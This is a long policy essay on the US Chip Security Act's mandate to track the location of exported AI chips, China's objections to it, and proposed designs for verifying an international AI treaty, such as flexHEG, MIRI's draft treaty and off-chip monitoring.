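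The United States could also trade its lead for concessions. Under President Biden, China made access to chips a priority in its talks with Washington. Under Trump, Washington has already traded away part of the lead by agreeing to H200 sales in return for a 25% tariff on the chips. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks defended the policy by arguing that Washington gains leverage when Chinese developers depend on American chips. Washington could in principle trade the lead for inspections in China instead, which would be more valuable than tariff revenue to anyone who fears an unmonitored Chinese programme. Scott would presumably answer that China might cheat, and that in a race with a single winner, cheating would do great harm to the other side. That is a strong objection to a treaty with weak verification.

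The lead is an argument against caps, but a much weaker one against checking chips at home. Neither a location check nor an ownership register takes computing away from American developers. A person could share all of Scott's beliefs about the race, refuse all limits on American training runs, and still want Commerce to know where the chips in Virginia are. To use the lead against checks, supporters would have to add that counting chips leads to limiting them, or that the register would be a target for spies.

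### Tracking in exchange for more sales

Supporters also argue that tracking would increase exports. The CAIS Action Fund says export officials must choose between broad restrictions, which hinder smugglers but push honest buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more sales, which means losing track of more chips. If officials could verify where a chip was, they could approve more sales. Cotton and Huizenga told Lutnick that tracking would "open new markets", and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, calls it essential to the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology. In a letter reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, some companies also predict "faster export approvals" and larger deals.

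The best defence of the reciprocity gap is that tracking gives the foreign buyer something in return. A data centre in Malaysia may need an American licence, and tracking makes that licence easier to grant. A data centre in Virginia needs no licence, so it would bear the cost of tracking and get nothing for it. On this account, their different positions justify the different treatment. The defence is weaker for countries whose buyers could already get chips freely. It also depends on a prediction about how Commerce will use its discretion over licences.

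Opponents of a government tracking mandate predict that it would drive buyers away. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade group ITI warns that a mandate would create "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" and push customers "toward alternatives". *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says a mandate risks damaging the trust on which American dominance depends.

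In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of the American rules. He fears the same could happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year before.

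The satellite case shows that buyers can leave, but it is only loosely comparable, because Congress reclassified satellites as munitions, a far heavier burden than periodic checks on a chip the buyer already has permission to own. The Huawei figure covers sales inside China, where American export bans and Beijing's policy shape the market and tracking plays no part. The figure does undercut one of the bill's supporters, the CAIS Action Fund, which still puts Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips a year. Outside China, buyers have few untracked alternatives while Huawei remains so far behind Nvidia in total computing power, though they could have more later.

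In November, Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking software, which makes it hard for industry to maintain its other complaint, that tracking is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund had already called this complaint a Catch-22, since trade groups opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as proof that the technology wouldn't work.

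### What Congress can pass

The last argument is that a bill against Chinese smuggling can win votes from people who agree on little else. Scott told the hearing that anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the defence bill. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported that the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 in March, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a still narrower measure, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that smugglers pay.

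The White House has not formally endorsed the Chip Security Act, but its 2025 AI plan told officials to explore location verification, so Republicans can vote for the Act as Trump's own policy. Attaching the Act to the defence bill also makes a veto unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending and the money for the Iran war, so he will "have to sign" almost anything attached to the defence bill.

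A domestic duty would probably have stopped the bill from passing, though the evidence is indirect. The Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that the same bill also lost a ban on state AI laws that Trump wanted, after resistance from both parties. So neither favouring American customers nor having the president's support was enough to keep these measures in the bill. A register of chips in American data centres would have faced opposition from the cloud companies, without a smuggling scandal to build support for it.

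What Congress can pass may change quickly, however. Huang's admission of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive led party leaders to compete to support a bill that Nvidia had resisted. US intelligence reportedly suspects the executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so what could pass in 2026 is a weak guide to what Congress should do in 2027.

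### Whether supporters want a treaty

People who back the bill for these reasons can want very different things afterwards. Scott describes a race with one winner, which leaves little room for a treaty that would bind both countries equally. Mast says that giving China "any capability, inroad, or advantage" would be "nonsensical", and Chinese inspectors in American data centres would surely count as an inroad. Supporters like these see the mandate as complete. Some hawks also want to remove chip policy from the president's control. The bills would turn export control into law that a future president "could not trade away over dinner", in the words of The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

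Warren comes closest to treating the mandate as a first step. At the December hearing she said that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the coming Congress. She was talking about domestic limits and didn't connect them to tracking or a treaty. In the same speech she said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI, so she evidently sees no conflict between controlling exports and regulating American companies.

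The CAIS Action Fund argues for the bill entirely on the grounds of American advantage and doesn't mention a treaty, although its parent organisation works on catastrophic risks from AI and might be expected to take an interest in international limits. Its staff may believe this argument, or they may think it will persuade a Republican senator.

A supporter of the mandate who also wants a treaty could reasonably argue for starting with exported chips. The mandate would fund firmware and landmark servers, and it would give officials practice at telling a smuggled chip from a slow network. Much of the technology would carry over to domestic chips, because the same model of chip goes to Malaysia and Virginia. But a later Congress would have to vote to extend the checks to chips in the United States, and supporters could no longer use the argument that has won votes for the export mandate, that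 the checks apply only to others.

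## The case that one-sided mandates make a treaty harder

A treaty limiting AI would put inspectors or monitoring software inside Chinese data centres. The worry about an export-only mandate is that Beijing will already see American chip checks as a spying tool or a way to hold China back when such a treaty is proposed, and will refuse them. Most of the evidence for this worry comes from Chinese officials, but in the statements described below they complain of backdoors, discrimination and economic coercion and do not mention a treaty. American chip companies criticise the same policies mostly because they fear losing sales, and some Western analysts do so because they doubt that export controls can achieve what Washington wants.

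### The summons over the H20

China first reacted to the Chip Security Act when it was still a bill, introduced in May 2025, that had not moved in Congress by late July. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) reports that on 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device. The ministry's examples included switching on a microphone remotely and sending data back to the maker. It suggested that people in the most secret posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the Trump administration published the AI plan that told officials to explore location verification.

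On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales to China in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Nvidia had already ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times.

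The CAC gave its reasons in a short public statement, which the state news agency Xinhua summarised in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The CAC referred to allegations of serious security risks in Nvidia's chips and to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. It also said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It did not name the experts or describe a particular flaw. It mentioned tracking and shutdown together, although tracking a chip does not require a way to shut it down.

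The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s it sold in China, and to hand over supporting documents. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater threat. The CAC had opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

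Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control, but the denial did not restore the market. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had been sending companies notices for several weeks to discourage them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They most strongly discouraged its use for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also had to reassure Beijing about its chips, according to the newsletter article *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

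A Chinese regulator cited a bill against a chip already on sale before the bill had even reached a vote. This is the best evidence for the objection, because it shows Chinese officials treating location tracking as a security threat before anyone had required it.

### What Chinese officials said in 2026

In 2026, Chinese officials complained more about export controls in general than about tracking. They seem to have come closest to discussing the Chip Security Act in July, after reports that the Senate would add it and two other China bills to the defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, acknowledged that the defence bill was a domestic matter but rejected its "negative content about China". He didn't discuss tracking, but he told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing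 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed several other export bills in April, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that China opposed overstretching "the concept of national security" and would take "necessary measures" if the bills became law, according to Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact*. In June the ministry urged Washington to end "discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

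The strongest language came in November, in response to the new US rule on renting out computing power. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for applying American law to dealings outside the United States, such as a Chinese company renting chips from a data centre in Malaysia. Guo also accused Washington of breaking understandings between the two governments.

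These complaints fit a position that China set out in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. China claimed that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed using technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to obstruct others. This is mainly a claim about access to technology, so a government could accept all of it and still disagree with Beijing about who should inspect whose data centres.

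### Companies that fear lost sales

A few days after the summons, Nvidia published a longer argument against building controls into chips, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber argues that hackers who found a way to operate a kill switch could disable hospital scanners or air-traffic systems that run on Nvidia hardware.

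Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system, and Reber says the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

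These are good arguments against kill switches, but they are weaker against location checks, which Reber doesn't mention. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* still presented the post as a plea to US policymakers to abandon both hardware-level tracking and features that disable chips. Reber did accept monitoring software if it was optional and the user controlled it. The tracking software that Nvidia now requires some foreign neoclouds to use doesn't seem to meet his standard, because it isn't optional for them.

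The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer said that its members wanted to stop diversion but could not support "blanket mandates" for unproven mechanisms on chips. He warned that the bill could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. DQIndia reported that the trade group ITI made a similar argument the same month and suggested giving the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff instead. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist who works on AI, told Asia Times that any system that recorded chips' locations would become a target for attackers.

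The companies have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The argument about trust still has some support, since buyers in China did become more suspicious of the H20, and the CAC cited the tracking proposal when it summoned Nvidia. But the companies want fewer mandates, not equal ones. If Congress extended the checks to American data centres, chipmakers would have to support them in their largest market too, and the SIA would presumably object more strongly.

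### Analysts who think chips are a poor bargaining tool

Some analysts oppose relying on export controls because they expect the controls to stop working. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer the chokepoint Washington takes them for, because smuggling is widespread and developers can do more with less computing by improving their algorithms. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite the controls and priced it far below its American rivals. The paper also argues that countries will increasingly compete over how widely they use AI, and that smaller models are often good enough for this.

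Chatham House faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It adds that repeated policy changes have made planning difficult for allies in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Biden planned worldwide limits on chip sales, Trump scrapped them and loosened controls on the H200, and Congress then moved to tighten the rules again. Chatham House would prefer the United States and its partners to agree on several layers of control, including computing thresholds and checks on who uses AI through the cloud. It argues that when each country makes its own rules, evasion tends to happen in the gaps between them.

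Chatham House argues that chips are becoming less decisive, though not that export controls make a treaty harder to reach. If it is right, Washington will have less to offer each year in return for inspections in China, so it should bargain soon. Chatham House concedes that the controls do limit the computing available to Chinese companies, so American chips are still worth something in a negotiation.

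The same argument is awkward for supporters of a treaty that works by counting chips. Better algorithms would weaken an export ban, but they would also make hidden clusters harder to find.

### Which complaints equal checks would answer

Critics of chip tracking often run together three different complaints:

- the mechanism may be a backdoor;
- the rule is unequal, even if the mechanism is honest;
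- the purpose of the rule is to hold China back.

Applying the same checks inside the United States would help with some of these much more than others.

Applying the mandate to American chips as well would only partly answer the fear of a backdoor. If the Pentagon ran the same tracking firmware on its own servers, that would be good evidence that American engineers did not think an outsider could easily exploit it. But the American government might still be able to exploit it, because whoever holds the keys that authorise firmware updates could send a harmless version to American servers and a different one to Chinese servers. To guard against this, Chinese engineers would need to inspect the code and have some control over updates, which several proposed designs try to allow.

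The fear of a backdoor also depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. An auditor who counts servers adds no code to a chip, so Commerce could avoid much of this fear by relying on audits, although a treaty's inspectors would need more than a count. The choice could also matter inside China, because a licensed sale to a Chinese buyer is an export, and the June text seems to require a mechanism for every exported chip.

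Equal checks would answer the complaint that the rule is unequal, at least for countries such as Malaysia and Germany. Those countries could still object to American control of the system.

Chinese officials mean something different by inequality. When China's commerce ministry calls American measures "discriminatory", it objects that the United States singles out China, not that the United States exempts itself. Even if the US Commerce Department tracked every chip in Virginia, China would still be a destination of concern and Singapore would not. Beijing would surely ask for reciprocal inspections if someone proposed inspecting its data centres. But Chinese officials have not publicly complained that the United States treats American chips at home differently from those abroad, which is the part of the problem Congress could fix most easily.

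Equal checks would not address the complaint that Washington wants to hold China back, and could slightly strengthen it. A register of domestic chips would help stop smugglers like those in the Texas case, so China would receive even fewer chips. Beijing can also cite many of the bill's supporters, who openly say they want to stay ahead of China.

Beijing can even see the sale of chips as hostile. When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip that was not advanced, and said selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that suspicion of the H20 in China rose sharply afterwards. If both banning a chip and selling it can look like ways to hold China back, tracking it honestly and equally is unlikely to persuade many people in Beijing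 otherwise.

A treaty could revive this complaint. If each country froze its stock of AI chips, the United States would keep about seven times as much computing power as China, even if the checks were identical everywhere. An agreement that Beijing considered fair would probably need to address how much computing power each side may have, as well as who gets checked.

### Beijing's own reasons to discourage Nvidia

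The reply to the objection is that Beijing would have discouraged purchases of the H20 anyway, to help Chinese chipmakers. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, claimed that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20. He said Chinese companies still bought the H20 because it moves data faster and because many developers already use Nvidia's CUDA software. The article also quotes a commentator who predicts that companies using Chinese chips will win in the end. A security warning could push buyers towards Huawei even while Nvidia's software remained better.

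The Micron case supports this reply. Chinese regulators failed Micron in 2023, two years before Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bill, so they found a security problem with an American chip without needing a tracking proposal. The later treatment of the H200 also supports the reply. In November 2026, Nvidia was selling only small amounts of the chip to China, and Beijing had been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

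But the industrial motive doesn't explain everything. If Beijing had cared only about Huawei's sales, it would have had little reason to be firmest about government and national security work, where a backdoor would do the most damage. The United States acted similarly in 2019, when it banned Huawei routers over fears of backdoors. Both governments have shown that they fear hardware designed by the other, and both have companies that benefit from that fear. Most likely, Beijing had both industrial and security motives for the H20 summons, and the American tracking proposal gave it a convenient public reason to act on them.

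If so, the mandate's effect on a treaty is probably smaller than the summons suggests. Dropping the tracking requirement would not make Beijing trust Nvidia. The requirement could still do some harm, because a Chinese negotiator who wanted to accept American-designed checks would first have to explain why the CAC had been wrong to treat them as a threat.

China's own export rules also weaken its complaint about long-arm jurisdiction. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Beijing then suspended the rule during a truce with Washington. Like the Chip Security Act, the rule would have continued to apply to a product after it left the country and placed duties on foreign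 companies.

Neither the United States nor China seems to object on principle to export rules that bind foreigners, and both have been willing to bargain over them. Asia Times reports that after talks in London in June 2025, China agreed to resume rare-earth shipments to the United States, and Washington agreed to allow sales of H20 chips, chip-design software and aircraft engine parts. China's commerce ministry later denied that it had asked for the H20.

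## The case for obligations that bind both sides

Researchers who design checks for AI treaties mostly assume that two rivals will keep an agreement only if each can check the other. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) illustrates the problem with Vice President JD Vance's answer when an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, because in an arms race he had to ask, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" A Chinese leader could ask the same about the United States. An export-only mandate would not help answer that question, since it gives Beijing no information about chips that stay in the United States.

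*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that satellites and intelligence agencies can show roughly how many data centres a rival is building and how much power they use, but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing. Outsiders need the rival's help to learn that. Under some agreements, each state therefore has to demonstrate its own compliance while it examines the other's. A government could in theory open its data centres without asking for similar access in return, but few would.

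Scher and Thiergart allow for an exception. They say Washington might not need China's cooperation if export controls and very strong security around American models preserved the American lead. It could then regulate American companies without fearing that foreign competitors would overtake them, at least in the short term. That period might be very short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

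### Equal now, equal later, or unequal for a price

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want equal duties from the start. Their draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI that is far more capable than people, and it would require every party to declare its chips within 120 days. They reject voluntary declarations because Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They concede that neither government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty.

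Another route is to regulate exports first and the exporter's own data centres later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design called flexHEG, which encloses each AI chip in a tamper-proof casing with a second processor that can verify, and optionally restrict, what the chip does. Export rules might first require early versions in less trusted countries, where years of use would expose the flaws. Governments and companies could adopt them for their own high-security sites. Then, perhaps after a serious AI incident, the major powers would extend the system to most data centres, including their own. The paper presents this sequence as hypothetical, but it also recommends putting hardware security requirements into export policy.

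The weakness of this route is that early buyers don't need the features a treaty would. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that other countries don't have to trust a mechanism that enforces one country's export controls. A chipmaker could satisfy the Commerce Department with a closed design that Beijing would never accept, and have no commercial reason to build a more open one. The damage might not be permanent, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a treaty could set a better standard for their replacements.

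Hastings-Woodhouse and Ammann, who also helped write the flexHEG proposal, suggest an unequal bargain. A state would promise not to develop frontier models in return for benefits such as subsidised access to the best existing ones. Inspectors would have to check that this state was not secretly training a frontier model, while the supplier would mainly have to show that it was delivering what it had promised. The benefits could also include chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires the other members to renounce them.

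A state that gave up its own models would worry about losing access to the supplier's. The flexHEG design would partly address this by running the supplier's model on chips that the recipient holds. The casing would stop the recipient from copying or altering the model, and the supplier could not take it back. But the supplier could still withhold the next version, and the old one might be worth little within a year or two. A commenter on Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's article asked, "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" Xi probably would not, since China has frontier developers of its own to give up, but Malaysia would give up much less and might accept it.

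### What the main designs cover

The main designs cover chips based on what they can do, so an American chip and a Chinese chip of the same speed fall under the same rule. The designs differ more in who controls that rule.

| Design | Chips covered | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | Military and other secret sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents, old or new | The United States and China, by consensus | Inspectors from both states, plus a technical body | Covered, with more automation and less access for foreigners |
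| FlexHEG (Aarne and Petrie) | In its widest form, all new data-centre AI chips; states register older ones and retrofit some | Several key states, or a large majority, sign each update | Anyone can read the design; an international body or the states themselves oversee factories and sample chips | Can be covered; an isolated site would release only short signed statements |
| Oxford report (Harack and colleagues) | AI chips in data centres, including small ones | The parties to each agreement | Each state checks the other, and both examine the checking equipment | Assumed to need checks; weapons are mostly out of reach |
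| Catalogue of mechanisms (Scher and Thiergart) | AI chips, possibly even in fairly small data centres | Left to negotiators | Visiting inspectors, or mechanisms on the chip | Written for AI projects that involve the state |

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China equal power over the system, and more than the other parties have. A German company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present in its data centre. Germany would have no veto unless Washington and Beijing let it join their council. Countries outside the treaty would fare worse, because parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

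None of these designs exempts armed forces outright. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work, so they look for checks that reveal very little beyond whether a state is complying. They judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect five years of work to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

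### One rule in Texas and Guizhou

Suppose a company in Texas owns a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 chips, and a company in the Chinese province of Guizhou owns a CloudMatrix 384, in which Huawei links 384 of its own. The MIRI draft lists both machines as examples of what it covers. Its threshold uses total processing performance, the same measure of chip speed that US export law uses. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is

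16 × 15,824 = 253,184.

The treaty's threshold is low. The recent US rule on remote access starts at 12,000,000, about 47 times as high. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would bring a Texas university under the treaty.

Both governments would have 120 days to place the machines in declared facilities and register each one's location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers and network links. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving either rack, even across town, would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until someone destroyed it under supervision.

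Suppose both owners want to train a model using 5 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for anything above 10²², so each owner would have to submit its code and data for approval. An American and a Chinese inspector would visit each site, check that the code used only approved methods, and sign or refuse to sign. Neither inspector could take any data away.

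So far the rule works the same way in both places, but it becomes harder to apply when the inspectors want evidence from the chips themselves. The chips in Texas would sign their reports with keys that Nvidia controls, and the chips in Guizhou would use Huawei's. The Chinese and American inspectors each have little reason to believe the other country's chipmaker. If the treaty relied on Nvidia's tracking software, the Guizhou rack presumably couldn't report at all.

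MIRI's draft would have monitors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and would halt production wherever they could not. For the Texas rack, this would mostly mean monitoring TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which is a problem because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

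### Sharing control of the chip

A manufacturer that answers to one government raises different fears depending on where its chips are. Beijing would worry that Nvidia's firmware was under-reporting what the chips in Texas had done. If the company in Guizhou bought Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's, Beijing would fear a backdoor, as it did with the H20. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so the suspicion is not far-fetched.

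One response is for engineers from both sides to examine the design together and make its designers justify each choice. This should work fairly well for software and the security processor's logic, especially if they come from open-source projects. It would be harder for existing commercial chips, whose makers tend to mix security features with proprietary ones and rush testing. Casings are harder still, because engineers have no mathematical way to prove that one will resist tampering. Aarne and Petrie think the two sides may have to design the casing jointly from scratch.

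An honest design is no use if the factory builds something else. Inspectors could take a random sample of finished devices and image their circuits in detail. If they sample a fraction *p* and a cheat has altered *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, a 99% chance of catching a batch of 5,000, and less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a large secret training run but a poor one against the theft of a model, which may require only one compromised device.

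The two governments could also share the keys that authorise firmware. In the flexHEG design, a chip would accept new rules only if several states, or a large majority of them, had signed the update. Requiring signatures from both Washington and Beijing would prevent the secretly altered updates described earlier, provided both read the code before signing.

However, shared keys create new leverage. Under the flexHEG proposal, chips might stop working unless they receive an update every three months or so, which keeps them secure and current. If each update needed both governments' signatures, either government could threaten to shut down data centres in both countries by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie discuss extending an old update's life during a dispute and keeping a baseline set of permitted uses that nobody can withdraw. Governments could also use the hardware only for verification.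 Chips would then keep running during a disagreement, although there would be a gap in the evidence.

If governments cannot agree on a single processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest installing two, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Both racks in the example would carry an American processor and a Chinese one, perhaps inside nested casings from each side. Security might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%. But someone could lock the device deliberately by making one processor give a different output. Reporting the mismatch to inspectors would be safer than letting it disable the device.

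### Monitoring from outside the chip

Equipment outside the chip avoids much of this argument, because the same power meter or network sensor works on both Nvidia and Huawei racks. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and pairing it with a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could process sensitive evidence without exposing it. Koopmanschap and Barten also think outside equipment might cover chips with no built-in security, though they call it an open question whether it would work in every case.

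Outside sensors are better at showing how hard a machine is working than what it is doing. Power readings alone, for example, cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators of those data centres were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

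Limiting a network connection's speed may be more reliable than interpreting its traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow link can carry the text a finished model produces, but it is too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, generates 200 gigabytes of updates per exchange. Over a link capped at one megabyte a second, which is enough for text, a single exchange would take more than two days, and a large training run normally needs thousands. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to the owner's code.

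Developers are learning to train with less communication, which would weaken the limit. The limit also would not stop a single group of chips from training a model on its own. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for its ban, so 128 would need about three months. A treaty with a threshold that low would also have to cap the chips' speed, make the groups smaller or keep inspectors on site.

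The more ambitious mechanisms are years away. Ansari rates 20 of them for readiness and finds that those most useful for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters on the chip, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters and another four years to deploy them widely. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Even on that estimate, a treaty signed in 2027 would depend mostly on people, cameras and meters. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven call for on-site inspectors and only four for monitoring equipment outside the chip.

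Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as a broken seal does, because they are unlikely to make anything that a determined state cannot open. This is a more realistic standard, but it requires inspectors to check the hardware in person, and in Texas they would include a Chinese inspector.

### How Washington could go first

The United States could apply some checks to itself before any treaty existed. Among published proposals, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* comes closest to having the country track its own civilian chips. It suggests adding tamper protection and attestation to the data centre standards under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies. Agencies could also require these features when they buy chips for high-security work. Federal use might reassure some foreign buyers, but companies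 without government customers could ignore the standard, and Beijing would not receive the attestation results.

Opening one American site to a pilot would let Beijing see for itself what was happening there. The flexHEG paper suggests that even a small batch of prototype chips could be used to run tests on AI models whose results other states could verify. Aarne and Petrie would use scarce prototypes to test finished models, which takes far fewer chips than monitoring a whole training run. They also describe developers informally publishing verifiable facts about how they trained a model, which might lead to an agreement. A pilot would be cheap and easy to end, but it could not show what was happening at any other site.

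*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the US government runs its own project to build AI as capable as people, the project should include a team to develop verification technology and work with other countries on standards. The team's engineers would have to think about checks on their own data centre from the beginning, though the proposal does not commit the government to accepting any.

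Congress could also add a conversion clause to the export mandate, extending the duty to chips in the United States once a rival accepted the same checks. Huizenga's June text has no such clause, and the flexHEG plan leaves the decision to later governments, so the idea seems to lack a sponsor. American companies would bear no added costs until a rival agreed, so the clause is the easiest step to offer but also a rather weak signal. Much would depend on who judged whether the rival had agreed. If the Secretary of Commerce did, Beijing would be relying on a promise that one American official could postpone indefinitely. The clause would also have to specify checks that work on Huawei's chips, which the current mandate doesn't need to do.

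Scher and colleagues describe an alternative timetable in which parties declare sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The United States could begin at home with the same large sites, which foreign intelligence agencies can probably find anyway, and leave small clusters for later. But a phased start inside a treaty gives a cheat more time to hide smaller clusters.

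### When one side owns more chips

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so identical rules would affect them very differently. If inspectors checked the same proportion of chips in each country, the United States would receive about seven visits for every one in China, and American companies could fairly complain. If each country instead accepted ten visits, a Chinese chip would be about seven times as likely to be checked as an American one, and Beijing could fairly complain.

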